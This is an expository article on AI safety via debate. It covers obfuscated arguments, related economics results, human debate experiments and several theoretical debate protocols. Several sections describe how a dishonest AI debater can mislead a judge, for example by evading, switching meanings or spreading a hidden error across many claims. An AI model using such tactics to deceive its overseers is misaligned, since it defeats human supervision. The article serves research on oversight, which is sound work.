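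The rules must also stop a liar from avoiding the honest debater's argument. Demski imagines a debate about 2 + 2. Alice breaks the sum into smaller ones and asks Bob which is wrong. Bob says he doesn't know, but argues that 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less, so the answer is 5. If Alice challenges him on 2 + 3, he can support it with another false sum of the same kind, and continue indefinitely. On a harder question, the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could check. Shah suggests requiring debaters to attack specific parts of each other's arguments, or examining both arguments in parallel, which would double the work.

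By the end of the discussion, Demski thought that every claim probably has a convincing false reply, but that these replies may be much harder to find than honest ones. Honest debaters could then win in practice as long as their opponents weren't clever enough to find the false replies. Demski accepted that for sufficiently intelligent debaters, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. This is a serious weakness in a method for supervising systems that are more capable than their judges. The remaining hope is that training finds honest replies first, which is a claim about learnability.

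Demski and Shah also found that they had been using "correct" in different ways. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is the true answer, but no debater could defend it. Shah says an honest debater would answer that nobody can know, or perhaps guess based on the typical ancient Greek diet. An honest equilibrium can therefore give supervisors only answers that debaters can justify with the available information, which excludes some true answers.

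### Rival experts in economics

Economists have studied similar contests, in which people with a stake in a decision try to influence the person making it. The results depend heavily on whether those people can lie.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition brings out all the relevant information. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party may be able to hide a fact but can't invent one. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' interests. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller has tested a car can treat the seller's silence about the result as bad news. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less informed, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.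 Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a related result from the same work, in which all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A zero-sum debate meets this condition if one debater has chosen the true answer and the other has not.

That result doesn't limit how much the parties can say. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, consider a listener who has time for only two arguments. Five facts each favour one of two sides, and the side with at least three is right. The debaters know all the facts and can't lie. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the number that lead the listener to the wrong conclusion depends on the rules:

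| Rules | Combinations that lead to a mistake |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks, under the best possible rules | 4 |
| Both debaters speak simultaneously, under the best possible rules | 5 |
| One debater speaks and the other replies, under the best possible rules | 3 |

Adding an opponent helps only if the opponent can reply. The best rules also require particular replies. In one version, if the first debater presents fact 1, the second can win only by showing that fact 2 favours its own side. If the second debater can't, the listener learns that facts 1 and 2 both favour the first. Fact 3 would not count as a reply, even though it is just as relevant to the question.

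People may have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok, and the students could reply with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, although its location was irrelevant to the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest this preference may not be a mistake, because a listener can learn more by expecting certain replies to certain arguments. The judge in feature debate takes each fact at face value, so better judging rules might prevent some of the errors Kovařík and Carey found.

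*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed experts with opposing interests who report to a decision-maker. The experts can lie, but the penalty for a false report grows with its distance from the truth. If there were no penalty, the reports would convey no information, and if lying were impossible, the experts would reveal everything. When the penalty is moderate, each expert sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time.

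Vaccari's model also has equilibria in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly. But they require the decision-maker to believe that an expert who makes an unexpected report has deliberately acted against their own interests. Standard requirements for reasonable beliefs rule these equilibria out. A proof that a debate game has some honest equilibrium could be similarly fragile if it relied on the judge reacting strangely to moves that no debater makes in that equilibrium.

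In Vaccari's model, experts incur a penalty for lying even if nobody exposes the lie. AI debaters are rewarded only according to the verdict, so a lie hurts them only if the opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge.

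## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The human debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 tested whether an honest player could show the judge where a lie was. At first, Barnes and colleagues had two debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, then showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They planned to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of the right or wrong answer. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

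The team then stopped trying to measure small differences and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate about a *Thinking Physics* puzzle. If honesty has the systematic advantage the theory predicts, honest debaters should be able to meet a target like this. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the team looked for a rule that would stop them.

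### Evasion, ambiguity and cross-examination

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked the opponent to imagine ice whose density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to track which objections the debaters had answered, and debaters often repeated the most persuasive parts of their case.

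The team therefore replaced free text with rounds that each address one objection from the previous round, so debaters no longer gain by changing the subject.

These narrower disputes made ambiguity more useful to liars. In one example, the liar argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does end up displacing more water, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The liar can pick whichever meaning suits the step under attack, and the honest debater has very little space to explain the switch.

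The team's remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made the statement. The copy's answers therefore can't depend on which meaning later becomes convenient. If it always answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it always answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two that conflict.

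People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. For example, when an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But they suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because a liar's answers have to agree with those of its copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

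Barnes and Christiano describe two further changes. Liars could stall by steering every round back to the same question, so the new rules deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater regains these points by reaching a real flaw, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing them. The second change is a scoring rule that gives debaters the best average score for stating the probability they believe. Without it, a liar could win by exaggerating. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the liar says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever gave the outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time.

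### An error that nobody can locate

One dishonest tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes came across an example while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. On the honest side, she was fairly sure the argument was flawed but couldn't say which step was wrong.

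The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but that would have meant weighing two whole arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to work in subjects where judges can't do that.

Barnes and Christiano call a long argument for a false conclusion an *obfuscated argument* if neither debater can find its flaw with reasonable effort. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that fails if any step is wrong, and exactly one is. Neither she nor Bob knows which one, although Bob knows the answer is false because he has a sound argument for a different answer. If he challenges one step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error, so Alice wins 99% of the time. Repeatedly dividing the argument in half doesn't help him, because each time he has to guess which half contains the error.

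Bob can honestly say only that there is a flaw somewhere and he can't find it. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, and checks a step at random. The step will be right in every sound argument and in 99% of the flawed ones, so a correct step raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.3%. Even after checking 50 different steps and finding no error, the judge should be only 67% confident.

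If the judge accepts any argument in which the critic can't find a flaw, liars will win with long arguments that contain hidden errors. If the judge sides with the critic instead, a liar can defeat any long, sound argument by claiming that it has a flaw somewhere. Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem either. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about liars forcing draws as about liars winning, because debates that always ended in draws would be useless.

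An honest debater can escape the dilemma by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes. Nobody knows the primes, but a quick test shows that the number is composite. A liar could argue that it is prime by choosing a number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is wrong without knowing something about the size of the factors. The liar can also say that the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake. But that proof is fairly short, so the honest debater can point out that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would fool a judge in practice. They are more worried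 about subjects where the judge can't tell how hard a mistake should be to find.

### How a liar builds such an argument

A liar can hide an error without knowing where it is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the liar chooses a supporting claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is false. The liar then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer.

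In a formal version, Alice wants to defend a false statement *F*. She chooses a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is false, it is claim 1. If *A* is true, it is claim 2, because *F* is false. Alice can then support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After two rounds she has four claims, each with a 25% chance of being false. After seven rounds she has 128, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

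The same thing can happen in a debate about counting, if the debaters can count short ranges exactly but only estimate long ones. Suppose Alice adds 1,000 to the true total for a very long range. She estimates the count for each half and spreads the extra 1,000 between them. Bob can only estimate too, so he can't tell which half is further off. Halving every range 20 times would produce 1,048,576 short ranges, only about 1,000 of which would contain an error. Bob has to guess at every split, so he reaches one of these errors about once in a thousand debates.

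Judges can't simply ban obfuscated arguments, because honest arguments can look the same. Obfuscated arguments and honest explanations of difficult physics both tend to be long, with many steps that all have to be right. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano give for comparison had more than 20 claims each and were still far from complete. An obfuscated argument also may not reflect how anyone reached the conclusion, but honest experts often have to give judges a different argument from the one that convinced them, because they relied on intuitions the judge doesn't share.

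One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may themselves be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that a certain approach to a problem will get messy but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

### The claim that fails

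Naming the false step would still defeat an obfuscated argument, so the theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power still holds. Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim that there is an efficient honest strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the problem as one in which the liar's strategy takes little computation, but the honest opponent has to solve an intractable problem to win.

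Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim with an argument whose steps a person could understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to write out. They now think that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can verify little more than the debaters could check in full. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate can verify would shrink from NEXP to MA, which is like NP except that the checker can make random choices.

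Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments beforehand, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, though it is close to how debate would probably run in practice. Barnes and Christiano add that if developers can check that many steps, they can skip the debate and use a model trained to imitate human judges to read both arguments in full.

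Debate can still handle some arguments that are too long for an unaided person, provided the debaters have enough computation to search them. It can also handle stable arguments, in which a false conclusion depends on many wrong steps, so Bob can expose it with a few random checks, as in the example of the 66 papers. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short nor stable enough.

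They are especially concerned about knowledge that comes from experience. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more conclusions than they can prove to a layperson to that standard in a reasonable time. An AI system might similarly rely on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. Barnes told Filan that to defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to say how well it worked on each half of the training data, let its opponent challenge one half, and repeat this with smaller and smaller parts. But an efficient system won't have recorded how well the rule worked on each part, so neither debater could tell which part of the claim was false.

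### Steps an AI can follow and a person can't

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, gives a computational version of the problem. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step, and adds a more powerful oracle for the AI debaters. The AI oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, plus some others, but it sometimes answers "I don't know".

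An AI system's reasoning may be much longer when a person has to be able to judge every step than when only the AI has to follow it. Computer scientists commonly assume that any computation can be translated into any other general form with only a polynomial increase in length. Human judgment is also a computation, so under this assumption there should be a version of the reasoning that people can judge. But a polynomial increase can still be enormous, since squaring the length would turn a million AI steps into a trillion human ones.

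The obvious way to save work is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's solution has 1,000 AI steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out would take a million steps. Instead, Alice writes her 1,000 AI steps, Bob picks one he says is wrong, and Alice expands only that one. Bob then picks one of the resulting steps for the judge to check. Alice has written 2,000 steps. With five levels instead of two, she would write 5,000 steps instead of 10<sup>15</sup>.

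This works only if Bob knows which AI step to pick. Alice can fill her solution with questions that the AI oracle answers with "I don't know", and claim to know the answers. If one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to examine the expansions of all of them, which again takes a million steps. For a number like RSA-2048, Alice could divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and say that none contains a factor. At most two of these statements would be false, and finding them would mean solving a problem believed to be intractable.

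The post explores a way for Bob to expose the bluff. He multiplies two large primes of his own and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know which ranges contain no factors, Bob can check, because he chose the factors. But one reader asked why the copy wouldn't say that it didn't know. The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob could show that the two problems were equally hard, and that nobody knew how to define this usefully. The trick also requires Bob to create a problem together with its solution, which is hard to do even once for some cryptographic puzzles.

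### How often this happens

The evidence from the human debates is suggestive at best. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at writing them. She was pessimistic herself, but said other people shouldn't necessarily believe the result. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI systems might be better than people at producing these arguments, so failures by human liars would not be very reassuring.

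Obfuscation may also be possible only in special circumstances. A reader of the 2024 post pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, perhaps in ways that can be recognised. Someone suggested in reply that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. For example, if the question is which option is best, Alice can offer the best she has found while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate if he has more computation than Alice, so supervisors could check whether the verdict depends on which debater gets more. This check doesn't help with prime factors, where a great deal of extra work may reveal nothing.

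Researchers still treat the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls ways of avoiding it an area of active research, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes it as a major obstacle that an earlier protocol avoids only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions. Both papers are judging what a dishonest debater could do, and nobody seems to have measured how often current language models do it. Win rates don't measure this, because an honest model that loses may have had no feasible way to find the flaw, missed a flaw it could have found, or found the flaw but failed to convince the judge. To separate these cases, researchers could plant errors in long arguments and record how much computation a critic needs to find them. However, this would test only planted errors, whose location is known, while a debater who makes an obfuscated argument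 doesn't know where the error is.

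## Debate rules that let an honest debater with limited computing power win

A liar can write an obfuscated argument with little computing power, but an honest debater would need far too much to refute it. Between 2023 and 2026, theorists published three sets of debate rules that remove this imbalance for some kinds of argument. The first requires Alice to write out every step of her reasoning. The other two let her leave most of it out, but she can win reliably only with arguments that still hold if a few of their supporting claims are wrong.

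### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 rules doubly-efficient debate, because both the judge and the honest debater can do their jobs with a reasonable amount of work. They describe a task as a list of instructions, some that a computer can follow mechanically and some that need human judgment. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A computer can do the statistics, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear". Someone who carried out the whole plan by hand might have to make thousands of such judgments.

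*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the simplest version of the rules:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Wherever the instructions call for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, which takes at most one human judgment. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

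Bob can find a false step by doing the task himself and comparing his record with Alice's. If her result is wrong, the records must differ somewhere, and the first difference is a mistake. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because Bob can check every step she writes. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power in time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*.

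Alice can also devise the plan herself. She then has to write out a justification for it, and Bob can attack any step of the justification or the work.

A person only has to answer the judge's question. The debaters also rely on human judgment at many steps, but they predict it from what they learned in training. After training, people no longer answer any questions, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate and trust Alice's answer only if Bob raised no objection.

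Real people disagree, so a second version of the rules allows for noisy judgments. Alice might say that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. The debaters then draw the answer at random, with a three-quarters chance of "flawed". To stop either of them rigging the draw, each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random if at least one debater chose at random. Any result up to 0.75 counts as "flawed". If Bob thinks three-quarters is the wrong figure, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

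The amount of work this version requires depends on how much small errors in these probabilities affect the result. *K* is the most that the chance of a final "yes" can shift, in percentage points, when every probability shifts by at most one point. If a large panel decides a question by majority and 90% of people agree, agreement has to fall by 40 points to change the majority, so *K* is about 100/40, or 2.5. In the earlier example of a plan with 1,000 steps, a 0.1% risk at each step raised the chance of failure from zero to 63%, so *K* is at least 63/0.1, or 630.

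The number of human judgments grows with *K*². For the 1,000-step plan, *K*² is about 400,000, so asking people about every step would be less work. Even with *K* = 1, the published rules have the judge collect roughly 20 million opinions on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a version of this theorem with different constants. A practical version might need far fewer opinions, but the theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task.

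A more serious limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes software, which under these rules would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The full argument for a rule of thumb that a model learned in training might be as long as the training data. The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human judgment very accurately on any question, and it treats that judgment as correct, so it does not protect against judges' systematic errors.

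### How little the judge has to read

A judge who checks a single step still has to know which step to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge can find and check one step in a record of a million steps by reading only about 23 bits.

No debate rules can reduce this much further. What the judge reads next may depend on the bits already read, so each extra bit at most doubles the number of places the judge might look. After 20 bits, there are about a million such places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must be able to reach any of them, and so must read about 20 bits. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time, can save only about three bits.

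These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few checks would be enough when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge has to consult human values during the debate, or when the debaters are real language models.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that doubly-efficient debate can settle an argument with many layers of sub-claims using a single human judgment, so human time is not the main obstacle, at least in theory. But the debaters have to work through all the layers first. With *q* sub-claims under each claim and *d* layers, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims at the bottom, which soon becomes too many even for a computer to work through. The next two sets of rules are meant to reduce the debaters' work.

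### Estimating where the error is

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, has to give them reasonable probabilities, but he doesn't have to say which of them is false. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
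2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of true and false ones is.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
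5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In the earlier obfuscated argument, one of 100 steps was wrong, and Alice won 99% of the time because Bob had to guess which one. Now Bob can say that the answer is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These statements are consistent. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. On average, she gains 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

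*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to reviewing code. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice's tests cover her code well, together they can show that it probably works, even if Bob doubts each test. If her code fails in a way neither of them can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

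### Why sound arguments can lose

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her steps are right, and Bob again says that her answer is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be right. Whichever step she picks, his estimate is off by only one percentage point, although he is completely wrong about the answer. If debaters can't tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw, the rules can't reward only the sound one, so prover-estimator debate rejects both.

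Alice can therefore count on winning only with a *stable* argument, one in which small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable ("rho-stable") if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε when Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. If a claim depends on whether most papers support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is about 4.

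Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 20%, an error of 0.8. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 0.2 on one of its sub-claims. If Alice picks that one, he must be off by at least 0.05 at the next level and 0.0125 at the one after that. If ρ were 100, he could shrink the same error to less than one in a million in three levels. The rules make up for this by multiplying the points at stake by ρ at each level, so Bob loses at least as much when Alice catches him as he gained from his earlier errors.

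The safety guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If no stable argument for a true answer exists, or Alice can't find one, supervisors lose a correct answer but don't have to accept a false one. Honest Alice also has to know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. If training fails because she lacks suitable arguments, her average score falls below a known threshold, so supervisors can tell that it failed.

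### What the estimator's guarantee leaves out

The proof that Bob can compete with any dishonest Alice starts with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false sub-claims equally likely. Each step identifies a way Alice could gain points on average from his probabilities and adjusts them to remove it. After a limited number of steps, Alice can no longer gain points on average from differences between his probabilities and the truth. The resulting Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice if each claim has few sub-claims.

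Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof also constructs Bob to beat one particular Alice, so the result is only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice has to fix her strategy first.

The adjustments also make Bob's probabilities right only on average. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day may be right over a whole year, and nobody can make money betting against the forecast unless they can tell which days will be wet. But the forecast is little help in predicting tomorrow's weather. Bob's probabilities can likewise be far from the truth on an individual question. The scores give Alice a reason to be honest on most questions, but the score in a single debate doesn't reliably show whether its answer is correct.

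The reward for honesty is also small. The last round is worth up to one point, but with three levels and ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees honest Alice an average of 1/4⁴, or about 0.004 points. Lying on a tenth of the questions would lower her average score by about 0.0004 points per debate, so it would take many debates to detect the difference in training. An older kind of debate, in which Bob picks sub-claims at random, would do much worse with many sub-claims. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, Bob might find a single hidden flaw only once in 970,299 debates.

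Bob's work also grows extremely fast with the number of sub-claims under each claim, because he has to consider every combination. The theorem's bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and roughly 10<sup>89</sup> for 99 papers. Alice would therefore have to arrange a large body of evidence in small groups without making her argument less stable.

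The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. The original definition limited changes in the conditional probability of one sub-claim given others. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, limits changes in the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors.

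### Objecting to a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It covers the same class of stable arguments, but Bob no longer has to estimate probabilities. At each level:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers have to imply the claim she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses.
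3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.

At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches that judgment.

In the earlier example, Alice said that 66 of 99 papers supported an assumption. Bob had slightly more than a 1/4 chance of finding a lie by checking one of the 66 at random, because a false conclusion would require at least 17 lies. If she says 50 papers support it, one lie is enough to make the conclusion false, but under the new rules Bob can win without finding it, by showing that a single error would reverse the result.

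The argument might have more levels. Whether a paper is sound could depend on 99 analyses, and each analysis on 99 details that a person can check. Suppose Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level. If her main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a paper she is lying about. If he does, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false claim about one of its analyses, and likewise for the details. He therefore has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of catching her in a single run of the debate. If he picks a true sub-claim at any level, she can tell the truth from then on and win that run.

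Bob has only a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in one run, but the debaters can repeat the debate. After 293 runs, the chance that he has missed the lie every time is below 1%. People have judged at most 293 details, while the full argument contains 99³, or 970,299. Alice lists 297 sub-claims per run, so she writes at most about 87,000 in total, less than a tenth of the full argument.

The number of runs depends heavily on the size of the majority:

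| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest possible lies if it is false | Chance of finding a lie at one level | Chance over three levels | Runs needed for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 | 41 | 46% | 9.5% | 47 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | About 1/4 | About 1/64 | 293 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 0.13% | 3,545 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |

The figures in the second row round 17/66 down to 1/4. The agreed limit on sensitivity determines which rows the rules allow. A stricter limit reduces the number of runs needed to check arguments, but it also excludes more sound arguments.

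### Measuring sensitivity

Bob measures sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing all of their answers would change the conclusion. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, which is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable.

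With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17. The weights of any 17 papers then add up to 1, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Bob can use the same weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob's chance of finding a wrong answer is therefore at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, it is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

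The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice's conclusion also requires that her data be the kind the 99 papers studied. A lie about this alone would overturn the conclusion, so this sub-claim gets a weight of 1. The total weight rises to about 4.9, so Bob checks this sub-claim about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. He then has at least a 20% chance of catching Alice whether she lied about the data or the papers.

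To use this strategy, Bob must understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. A computer making weighted random choices would have the same guarantee. If Bob suspects a particular paper, he can do better by choosing it, but the theorem doesn't depend on his doing so. Refuting a lie in a stable argument therefore takes much less skill than the original proposal assumed, because the liar must tell many lies to win.

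The strategy works against every Alice and on every individual question, so it avoids the average-case and Stackelberg limitations of prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice wins every run if she can find a stable argument and answer all its sub-claims. If the debate is repeated often enough, honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters.

But this guarantee depends on a judge who makes no mistakes. If one loss is enough to reject Alice's claim, and the judge is wrong about 1% of the final sub-claims, an honest Alice has only a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs. Asking several people each question would correct only the random mistakes.

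### A limit on all such rules

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other rules can do much better under the same assumptions. To strengthen the result, the proof combines the judge and an honest Bob into a single "checker", who sees Alice's whole argument, can ask her anything, and can look up *m* human judgments. If there are *d* levels and the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, there is always another set of human judgments that would reverse the conclusion, but the checker can distinguish it from the actual set with an advantage of at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

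To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgments. With three levels, that minimum is 63 when ρ is 4 and 122,500 when ρ is 50. The protocol uses more than the minimum (293 judgments when ρ is 4), but both figures grow with ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

In the example of 50 papers, suppose Alice's conclusion is false because one of them doesn't support it. If the checker looks at ten papers without knowing which one is the problem, it has a 20% chance of finding it. Asking Alice doesn't help, because a liar can say exactly what an honest debater would say.

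This lower bound is consistent with the earlier result that one human judgment can be enough, because the checker's *m* judgments include Bob's own predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob makes all of those predictions and the judge asks a person only once. The bound sets a minimum on the combined work of an honest Bob and the judge, however they divide it.

The bound has two main assumptions. The first is that all the questions at the bottom are different. If 99 sub-claims came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. The second is that human judgment is a black box, so the checker can learn a person's answer to a question only by looking it up. All earlier theoretical work on debate also made the second assumption.

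Real judgments are more closely related. An experienced reviewer who finds one careless paper will look more closely at others from the same laboratory. A debater with this kind of knowledge might find errors much faster than the bound suggests. Proving that it always can would require an assumption about how human judgments relate to one another. The paper calls it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, which the stronger methods in complexity theory would require. It suggests that rules might instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but does not say how.

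### Whether stable arguments need a second debater

If random checks are enough to expose a false argument, the judge might be able to make them without Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols that use a single untrusted AI system. They think debate's assumptions may be unrealistic, especially that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The first criticism is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can beat a far more powerful opponent.

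The main protocols cover calculations whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgments change. The number of judgments the judge must check is then proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the total. In one version, one debater, Alice, cryptographically commits to all her answers in advance, so she can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check. She must also prove that she did the rest of the calculation correctly.

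Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no such protocol can work for every calculation involving a black box. If the result depends on every human judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. A single system therefore has difficulty with the same fragile arguments that make the two later debate protocols fail.

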